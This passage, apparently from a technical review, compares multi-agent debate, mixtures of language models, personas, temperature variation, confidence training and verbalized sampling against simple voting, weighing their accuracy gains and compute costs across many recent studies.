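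Many favourable results show only that a mixture beats its average member. The mixed debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama described earlier had this weakness. *PACE* (2026) rechecked those results and found that mixing beat the better of the two single-model debates in three of four designs, but the original experiment had no self-consistency baseline for the mixture. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared debates among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that most mixed groups scored between the worst and best single-model groups.

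### The best evidence for mixing

Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, used a harder baseline, the best single model sampled three times. They chose teams of three from 11 models of similar size, based on accuracy and two measures of difference: how rarely the models failed on the same questions, and how differently they spread probability over the answer options. They chose the teams using questions that were not in the test.

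Across seven benchmarks, the chosen teams scored 75.5% and the repeated model 71.9%. A team of the three most accurate models scored 74.7%, so most of the gain came from combining strong models, and choosing them for their differences added 0.8 points. The strongest models also tended to be the most alike.

However, the models had to answer with a single letter. Self-consistency gets much of its benefit from varied chains of reasoning, so the comparison was against a weak version of the method.

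Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found a similar benefit with stronger models. They gave 113 yes-or-no questions about world events to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting, then combined the forecasts. The best team of five forecasts used two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. On the paper's scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best team without Grok scored about 1.7 points lower, while excluding either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered the score by less than 0.1. Grok was only the third most accurate model alone, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other models.

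The paper emphasizes that the best team never relies on a single model, but a team of five had to mix models because the rules allowed at most three forecasts from each. A separate test without that limit gives better evidence for mixing. Combining GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best combinations on the same questions they used to score them.

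### The best evidence against it

In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested mixtures of up to 23 models on difficult science questions. They compared several ways of choosing the models and combined them by voting, having a judge pick an answer, or sending each question to one model. Larger pools usually did worse than their best member, even though adding models kept raising the chance that at least one had the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, only groups from a single model family beat their best member.

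The best member was a strong baseline because it also got five attempts. On that exam, the best single model scored 29.4% with one answer, 32.2% with a vote over five and 36.5% when a judge chose among its five answers. The models in the pools ranged from 2 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, so part of the loss is the known harm from including weaker members. The program also grouped free-text answers by their embeddings before counting votes, so differences in phrasing may have split the vote for a correct answer.

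Choosing specialist models did not help either. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for physics and chemistry did no better in those subjects than the ordinary version, so a model's description is a poor guide to whether it can answer questions that another model gets wrong.

### Choosing an answer or blending them

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that mixing pays only if the system can pick out the best response. Let M be the average quality of the mixed team's responses, O the average quality of its best response, and μ the quality of the best single model. A selector of quality s, where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect choice, produces an average quality of sO + (1 − s)M. Mixing then beats the single model when

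s > (μ − M) / (O − M)

If the single model scores 8 out of 10, the mixed responses average 7 and the best of them averages 9, the selector has to score above 0.5 to beat the single model, on a scale where 0 matches the average response and 1 means always picking the best. Blending all the responses gives up the chance to keep the best one.

The experiment covered 42 tasks. Against a single-model baseline, a team of different models had a win rate of 81% when judges picked one of its responses and 18% when a model blended them. A team of identical models with judges had a win rate of 51%. The judging was partly circular, and win rates fell by between 53% and 67% when independent judges did the scoring, though the methods ranked in largely the same order.

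The argument also assumes that repeated samples from one model are too alike for selection to help. That may be true of some writing tasks, but not of mathematics. Bay and Yearick's small model usually produced at least one correct answer across its samples, even on problems it mostly got wrong. Self-MoA also did well by blending, so selection can't explain the whole dispute.

### Changing models, temperatures and personas separately

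*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) varied each kind of difference between agents in turn. It used 23 open-weight models, most with 32 billion parameters or fewer, in more than 5,500 runs. The debates followed Du and colleagues' procedure, usually with three agents and three rounds, and were compared with a vote over nine independent answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The personas in the last column were chosen to be as different as possible.

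| Task | One agent | Vote over nine | Debate | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | 73.9 |

Debate beat a single agent on three tasks but never clearly beat the vote, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote.

Mixing **temperatures** made no detectable difference to accuracy. Votes over samples drawn at a range of temperatures from 0.5 to 1.0 were 0.1 to 0.4 points less accurate than votes over samples drawn at one temperature, which is within the noise.

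Combining **different models** did not give debate an advantage over voting. The study compared debate in 80 teams of three models with a vote over nine answers from each team's models. Debate averaged 88.4% accuracy and voting averaged 89.4%. Accuracy rose with the members' ability, from 75.6% for teams of three weak models to 93.7% for teams of three strong ones.

This negative result concerns debating, not mixing models. In 19 cases, a weak or middling team that debated beat one answer from its best member by at least 10 points, and voting among the same models gained even more. Comparing the team with nine answers from that member would have been a harder test. Mixed teams also overturned 64% of their wrong first majorities, compared with 43% for single-model teams. Some of these corrections were probably easy, since two weak models can outvote a strong one on a question that isn't very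 hard.

**Personas** lowered accuracy. To test whether their variety was the cause, Ferreira and colleagues gave each model 11 persona trios, ranging from nearly identical to as different as possible. The nearly identical trios did worst, scoring 4.3 points below debate without personas on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. More varied trios did about as well or slightly better. The researchers conclude that playing any persona makes a small model less accurate, and that variety recovers part of the loss.

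These results don't generalize to all personas, because all these trios came from a list of deliberately extreme characters, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. The loss also varied by 21 points between personas and was smaller for stronger models. A sensible role might cause little or no loss.

When ten mixed teams debated, accuracy rose from 84.6% before the agents read one another's answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed nearly flat through the fifth round.

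The study also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. A model's context window limits how much text it can handle at once, including its own reply. In long debates among reasoning models, the transcript filled the window, the agents returned empty answers, and the scoring program marked them wrong. One model scored 24% on GPQA with a window of 16,000 tokens and 82% with 131,000. In one comparison, fixing the problem shrank debate's deficit against voting from 1.84 points to 0.06. The study recommends a window that can hold the number of agents times the number of rounds times the length of each turn. Seven agents each writing 10,000 tokens per round for three rounds would need about 210,000 tokens.

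### Different errors or only a different style?

Personas can change how a model presents itself without changing its judgements much. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, occupation and political views. In free-form introductions, the models mentioned their assigned gender 89% of the time and their country 86%. But when the models rated moral scenarios, their persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. One small model, Qwen3-4B, gave the same rating under every persona in 17 of 131 scenarios.

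On a personality questionnaire, the simulated populations also failed to match the spread of 2,058 real people. Most formed tighter clusters, and increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped. In two tests, fine-tuning a model for role-play narrowed its range further. But the results varied by task, and the study included none of the leading proprietary models. It also measured opinions and personality, so it can't show directly whether personas change factual errors.

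Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They varied personas and models separately in groups of Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured diversity by the Vendi score of the agents' full responses. The table shows the results for voting on ARC, a set of school science questions.

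| Group | Vendi score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 1.20 | 81.3% |
| One model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% |
| Different models, no personas | 1.25 | 83.8% |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% |

Personas raised the diversity score about three times as much as mixing models did, but they barely changed accuracy. Mixing models improved accuracy more, though some of that gain may reflect the baseline, which averages single-model groups, including those of the weakest model. Personas did seem to help once the models were mixed. These personas were more conventional roles, such as an expert mathematician, which may explain why the results differ from Ferreira's.

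The paper's main claim that two diverse agents can match 16 identical ones is less convincing for voting. A vote between two agents can't correct an error, because when they disagree, breaking the tie at random is no better than picking one agent's answer. The two-agent result must therefore come partly from stronger agents, better prompts or fewer unreadable answers.

When Ferreira and colleagues gave agents increasingly different personas, the agents' first answers did not disagree any more often, which is another sign that personas mainly affect style. Changing the temperature mostly varies which of a model's usual answers appears. Using different models is the most reliable of the three ways to change which errors the agents make, provided that the models are about equally good and someone has checked that they fail on different questions.

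A user who wants a varied set of answers needs that check less. Different personas or thinking styles can widen the range of ideas, as they did in Creative-MAD, even if they don't improve factual accuracy. Using different models also helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) trained a router to send each prompt to the one or two models most likely to give varied, high-quality answers, and this covered more of the good answers. The user can keep answers from each model instead of discarding all but one, as a vote or debate requires.

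## Which changes to the procedure keep useful disagreement, and what do they cost?

A group can also disagree more usefully without changing its members, if they start from different answers, read different messages or reply differently. Changes of this kind include Creative-MAD, writing before talking, random subgroups, Estornell and Liu's pruning and refutation, and skipping the debate when agents already agree. Most papers compare such changes with standard debate, which often loses to a plain vote. The gain over a vote is therefore more useful to know, and it is usually much smaller.

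### Choosing varied first answers

A debate is more likely to end with the right answer if at least one agent starts with it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, improve the odds by sampling more answers than they need:

1. Sample ten answers independently.
2. Pick five of them one at a time, preferring any answer that is not yet in the set.
3. Use these five as the agents' first answers and run the debate as usual.

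If each sample has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of five is right 41% of the time, and at least one of ten 65%. The selection keeps a right answer if the ten samples contain one and include no more than five different answers. The agents then revise as before. In Choi and colleagues' count model, revision doesn't change an agent's expected belief, so any benefit must come from the better starting set.

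Zhu and colleagues prove that varied first answers help, but they assume that starting with more distinct answers never makes a debate less likely to succeed. That assumption is doubtful on easy questions. Suppose six of the ten samples are right, two share one mistake, and the other two each make a different mistake. A vote over all ten would be correct, but the selection takes one copy of each of the four distinct answers and one more, so the right answer gets at most two of the five places.

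In the experiments, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the five initial ones rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 had not made Qwen's answers more varied, because the model often gave the same answer in a different language, such as Korean.

Selecting for variety in the text may not work as well. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) selected samples by their embeddings instead of their final answers and found no improvement in pass@k on GSM8K. The method also spends most of its compute on drawing the pool of samples, which a vote could use directly.

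### Stating confidence

The same team had each agent attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. Because models tend to be overconfident, they trained the agents with a reward proportional to

z ln w + (1 − z) ln(1 − w)

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and w is the stated confidence, rescaled to between 0 and 1. An agent that states 0.9 loses 0.11 if right and 2.30 if wrong. Its average reward is highest when w equals its real chance of being right. Further training rewarded agents for reaching the right answer after reading the others' answers and scores.

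In the count model, each answer an agent reads now adds its confidence to the count instead of adding 1. The agent in the earlier example starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, then reads three answers from similar peers. If right answers have a confidence of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, the agent's expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.64. That belief falls if the agents are more confident in wrong answers than in right ones, as they may be when they share a misconception.

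The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Vote over five | Standard debate | Varied first answers | Confidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 70.3% | 74.9% | 75.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 66.7% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 70.8% |

With the two models, debate that started from varied first answers scored 4.6 and 2.8 points higher than standard debate, but only about 0.7 and 1.0 points higher than the vote. It took 30 model calls, compared with five for the vote. On MMLU, the largest benchmark, it scored about two points below the vote with both models, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent.

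Confidence scores did better, beating the vote by about 1.3 and 2.5 points. Some of this gain may come from training, since the vote used untrained models. With the same debate training but no confidence reward, the version with varied first answers scored 74.0% and 70.0%, so confidence itself seems to add one or two points. The gains also carried over to two benchmarks not used in training, so it is less likely that the agents had just learned the test format.

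However, a vote already provides a good measure of confidence. On a set of hard questions, Zhu and colleagues found that the trained agents' stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 76% of the time. The share of samples that agreed with the answer was higher for the right one about 85% of the time. Measuring agreement takes several samples, but a vote already requires them.

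As a side effect of the training, agents also learned to skip the discussion and print only an answer, so the team added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced". This may have restored the discussion, or it may only have made the output look like discussion.

### Passing on the dissenting answers

Agents in a standard debate read the majority's answer several times and a dissenter's once. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, try to correct this imbalance with Diversity-Aware Retention (DAR). After each round:

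1. A program finds the most common answer and calculates an uncertainty score for each response from the probabilities of its tokens.
2. Another model instance reads all the responses and lists the agents whose answers differ most from one another and from the majority.
3. The program passes on those agents' responses unchanged, along with the scores and the majority answer. If the list is empty, it passes on everything.
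4. The agents revise, and a vote after the last round decides.

Suppose five agents answer A, A, A, A and B. In a standard debate, each agent sees all five answers, including its own. Under DAR, in the paper's illustration, the four agents that chose A see only their own answer and B. The agent that chose B sees all five, because it would learn nothing new from its own answer. Across the group, B's share of the answers the agents see rises from 20% to 38%.

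This helps if B is right and hurts if B is wrong. The count model can show how much, using a question with two possible answers that the language model gets right 60% of the time. The agents again start with counts of 3 and 2.

| Four-to-one splits | How often | Right answer wins after standard debate | Right answer wins after DAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone dissenter is right | 23% | 32% | 57% |
| Lone dissenter is wrong | 77% | 84% | 68% |
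| All | 100% | 72% | 65% |

Showing agents the dissenting answer makes them much more likely to correct a mistake, but it lowers overall accuracy because most lone dissenters are wrong. Keeping the first vote would have given the right answer 77% of the time. If the model gets the question right only 40% of the time, the dissenter is usually right, and DAR raises accuracy from 28% to 35%. So amplifying a minority answer helps on questions where the model's usual answer is wrong, but nobody knows in advance which questions those are.

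The same risk applies to any procedure that gives dissenters more influence. The paper argues that DAR doesn't reduce accuracy when the majority is right, because it never discards the majority's responses for every agent, but the example shows that this isn't enough. DAR can help on ordinary questions only if the agents can tell a good dissenting argument from a bad one, an ability the count model leaves out.

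Nguyen and colleagues tested DAR with four small models on six benchmarks. Their main results use whichever of two rounds scored higher on each benchmark, which favours the debates. The table instead gives average accuracy after one round of revision, calculated from their detailed results.

| Model | Standard debate, four agents | DAR, four agents | Vote over four | Vote over eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
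| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.0% | 54.5% | 50.4% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2% | 63.9% | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 69.3% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 70.9% | 68.5% | 71.9% |

DAR beat standard debate with every model and the four-answer vote with three of them. But with four agents and one revision, it needs at least nine calls, and a vote over eight answers beat it every time. With eight agents, DAR scored 1.7 to 2.8 points above the eight-answer vote, but it needs at least 17 calls, and the paper doesn't report a vote of that size.

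Some of these gains may come from replacing answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Falcon's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 60.5% with one answer to 88.8% with a vote over two. A two-way vote can't correct that many mistakes, so many of the single answers were probably unreadable.

It is also unclear how much the disagreement matters. When the filter kept the most similar responses instead of the most different ones, Qwen2.5-3B still achieved more than three-quarters of DAR's improvement over standard debate on both arithmetic and formal logic. Much of the benefit may come from agents reading less text or seeing the majority answer and the uncertainty scores. In practice, the filter also removed far less than in the five-agent example, passing on an average of 5.5 to 6.1 responses with eight agents. The extra call made each round of a four-agent debate take 3% to 14% longer than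 a standard round.

### Reading fewer peers

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CortexDebate*, choose a separate set of peers for each agent. Before each round, the program gives every possible sender a weight:

W = C × R × I / S

C estimates the sender's ability from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. R is the sender's average stated confidence, capped at 0.8. I is one minus the average similarity between the sender's and the recipient's earlier answers, which gives more weight to peers that disagree. S counts the exchanges the sender could have joined but didn't. Each recipient reads only the peers whose weight is at least average, and the debate ends when all the models agree or after five rounds.

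The formula, which comes from a management consultancy's definition of trust, doesn't consistently protect dissent. The factor I helps an agent with an unusual answer, but S counts against an agent that the others have ignored, so an agent excluded early is more likely to be excluded again. As defined, S is also zero before the first round, so a program has to handle that case separately.

The team tested five different models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The larger of its two experiments compared the method with a vote in which each model answered once.

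| Benchmark | Vote over five | Standard debate | CortexDebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.4% | 49.2% | 56.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 46.3% | 48.4% | 58.9% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 30.6% | 36.6% |

These gains over a vote, between 7.5 and 12.6 points, are the largest of any method here. But the debate could use up to 30 calls, compared with five for the vote. The GPQA row is also hard to interpret because the paper reports testing 1,000 questions from a set it describes as having 448.

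Having each agent read fewer peers cut the average context on MATH to about 3,400 tokens, compared with 6,400 in standard debate and 1,300 for the vote. Shorter input explains only part of the higher accuracy. In a smaller experiment on eight benchmarks, sparse debate without the weights scored 62.7, compared with 60.5 when every agent read all the others. Weighting peers by ability and confidence raised the score to 66.7, and adding the other two factors raised it to 69.4.

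After five rounds, 95.5% of CortexDebate's debates had reached full agreement, compared with 86.5% of standard debates. CortexDebate may help a group find a better answer, but it would not give more varied answers to a user who repeats the question.

### Replying to a particular agent

An agent in a standard debate can change its answer without addressing anyone's argument. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes TrueMAD, in which each agent first writes a separate message to every other agent about that agent's solution. The message can support the solution, point out an error, suggest an improvement or ask a question. Each agent then revises its answer after reading both the usual responses and its own messages.

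TrueMAD takes N + (T − 1)N² calls with N agents and T rounds, counting the first answers as a round. The experiments used four agents and five rounds, so TrueMAD needed 68 calls, compared with 20 for standard debate.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B, TrueMAD raised the accuracy of the final majority answer from 29.6% to 34.8% on AIME, from 52.9% to 56.7% on GPQA-Diamond and from 76.5% to 78.0% on TruthfulQA. To check whether extra computation explained the gains, Bao and colleagues used the same number of additional calls for general notes about the group's answers, or for each agent's criticism of its own answer. The table shows the average accuracy of individual agents after the last round.

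| Procedure | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard debate | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| General notes | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| Self-criticism | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| TrueMAD | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

Addressing a particular peer therefore seems to add about two to four points beyond the gain from the extra calls. This estimate is uncertain because AIME has only 90 problems here and each procedure started from its own first answers.

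The results also provide some evidence that the change helped good arguments more than bad ones. Where at most one of the four agents was right at first, final accuracy was 14.7% on AIME, against 7.6% in standard debate, and it rose by seven to nine points on the other two benchmarks. When exactly one agent on AIME was right, at least one other agent was right in the next round 55% of the time, up from 25%. Where at least three agents were right at first, accuracy stayed within two points of standard debate on all three benchmarks.

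However, the paper does not include a vote over any number of independent answers, including 68. Turning on the model's reasoning mode may also improve its accuracy with much less compute. The model scored 23% on AIME by itself, presumably with reasoning off. In Althoubi's study, the much smaller Qwen3-8B usually got 83% of its AIME problems right with reasoning on. The two studies may have used problems from different years, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

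### Asking for several answers at once

On open-ended tasks, a prompt can produce variety without debate. In verbalized sampling, which a different Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model lists several answers and gives each a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example prompt that asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. A program can then draw one joke according to the stated probabilities, or the user can keep all five.

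The method rests on an explanation of why preference training causes collapse. Human raters tend to prefer familiar text. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* summarizes the finding, they favour responses that the base model considers likelier, even among responses that are equally correct. Preference training usually rewards a high rating r but penalizes departures from the base model, with a strength β. The ideal result gives answer y the probability

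p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the base model's probability. If raters add α ln p₀(y) to an answer's real quality, the formula becomes

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Suppose the base model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, a thief in 30% and a weaver in 10%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and training changes the shares to 78%, 20% and 2%. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the model is learning the raters' taste accurately.

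According to this account, a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, while a model asked for a list gives a typical list, which can still contain varied jokes. The list format may also help because the model writes each item with the earlier ones in context. *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) found a similar effect in machine translation. Two independent samples were identical about 90% of the time, but a second sample written with the first in context almost never repeated it. With many samples, however, this method produced more repeats than independent sampling.

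Verbalized sampling can make a model's answers more varied, but asking for probabilities may not be the reason. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* measured the share of valid answers to simple questions that a model gave in its first 20 attempts. GPT-4o covered 67% when asked for all the answers and 62% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 67% either way. With the original wording of verbalized sampling, both models covered less, at 56% and 60%. A plain request for a list is therefore also a reasonable baseline, and *Gacha Decoding* (2026) tests against both this and verbalized sampling. Neither needs a temperature setting, which many current models don't offer.

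Prompting also leaves the model's underlying preferences in place. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) changes them directly by restoring some of the model's layers to their state before later training, which still increased diversity when combined with verbalized sampling. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep rare but good responses in the training data or reward novelty. All of these methods require access to the model's weights or training, whereas prompting for a list of responses does not.

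### What 15 calls buy

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each answer has 300, and a debater reads the prompt and all five current answers, including its own, before each revision. The table compares several ways to use up to 15 calls.

| Procedure | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over 15 answers | 15 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Five agents, two revisions | 15 | 16,500 | 4,500 |
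| Ten first answers, five kept, one revision | 15 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| Verbalized sampling, five answers per call | 3 | 300 | 4,500 |
| Verbalized sampling, five answers per call | 15 | 1,500 | 22,500 |

The debate with two revisions processes 3.5 times as many tokens as the vote. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the debate costs about 1.6 times as much as the vote. Within this budget, TrueMAD could run only three agents with one revision, which takes 12 calls, while DAR could run seven agents with one revision.

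When a question has one right answer, voting is the natural first choice. On a two-answer question that the model gets right 60% of the time, a vote over 15 answers is right 79% of the time, and a vote over five is right 68% of the time. The discussion in a five-agent debate therefore has to raise accuracy from 68% to 79% to match the larger vote. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the larger vote falls to 21% and the smaller one to 32%, so a debate can match the larger vote without improving on the smaller one. Verbalized sampling is a poor fit for this goal because a later solution in the list can copy an earlier mistake, so 15 listed solutions provide less evidence than 15 separate ones.

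**For a varied set**, the user should keep the 15 independent answers and skip the vote. If 80% of a model's metaphors for time involve a river, 15 samples will contain three that don't, on average. The debate ends with five answers that have probably become similar, and it normally returns only one. Three calls of verbalized sampling also produce 15 answers, probably with fewer repeats, and the model writes no more than it does in the other procedures. If each user is to receive only one answer, the program should draw it at random from the list, because always choosing the answer with the highest stated probability could favor river metaphors again.
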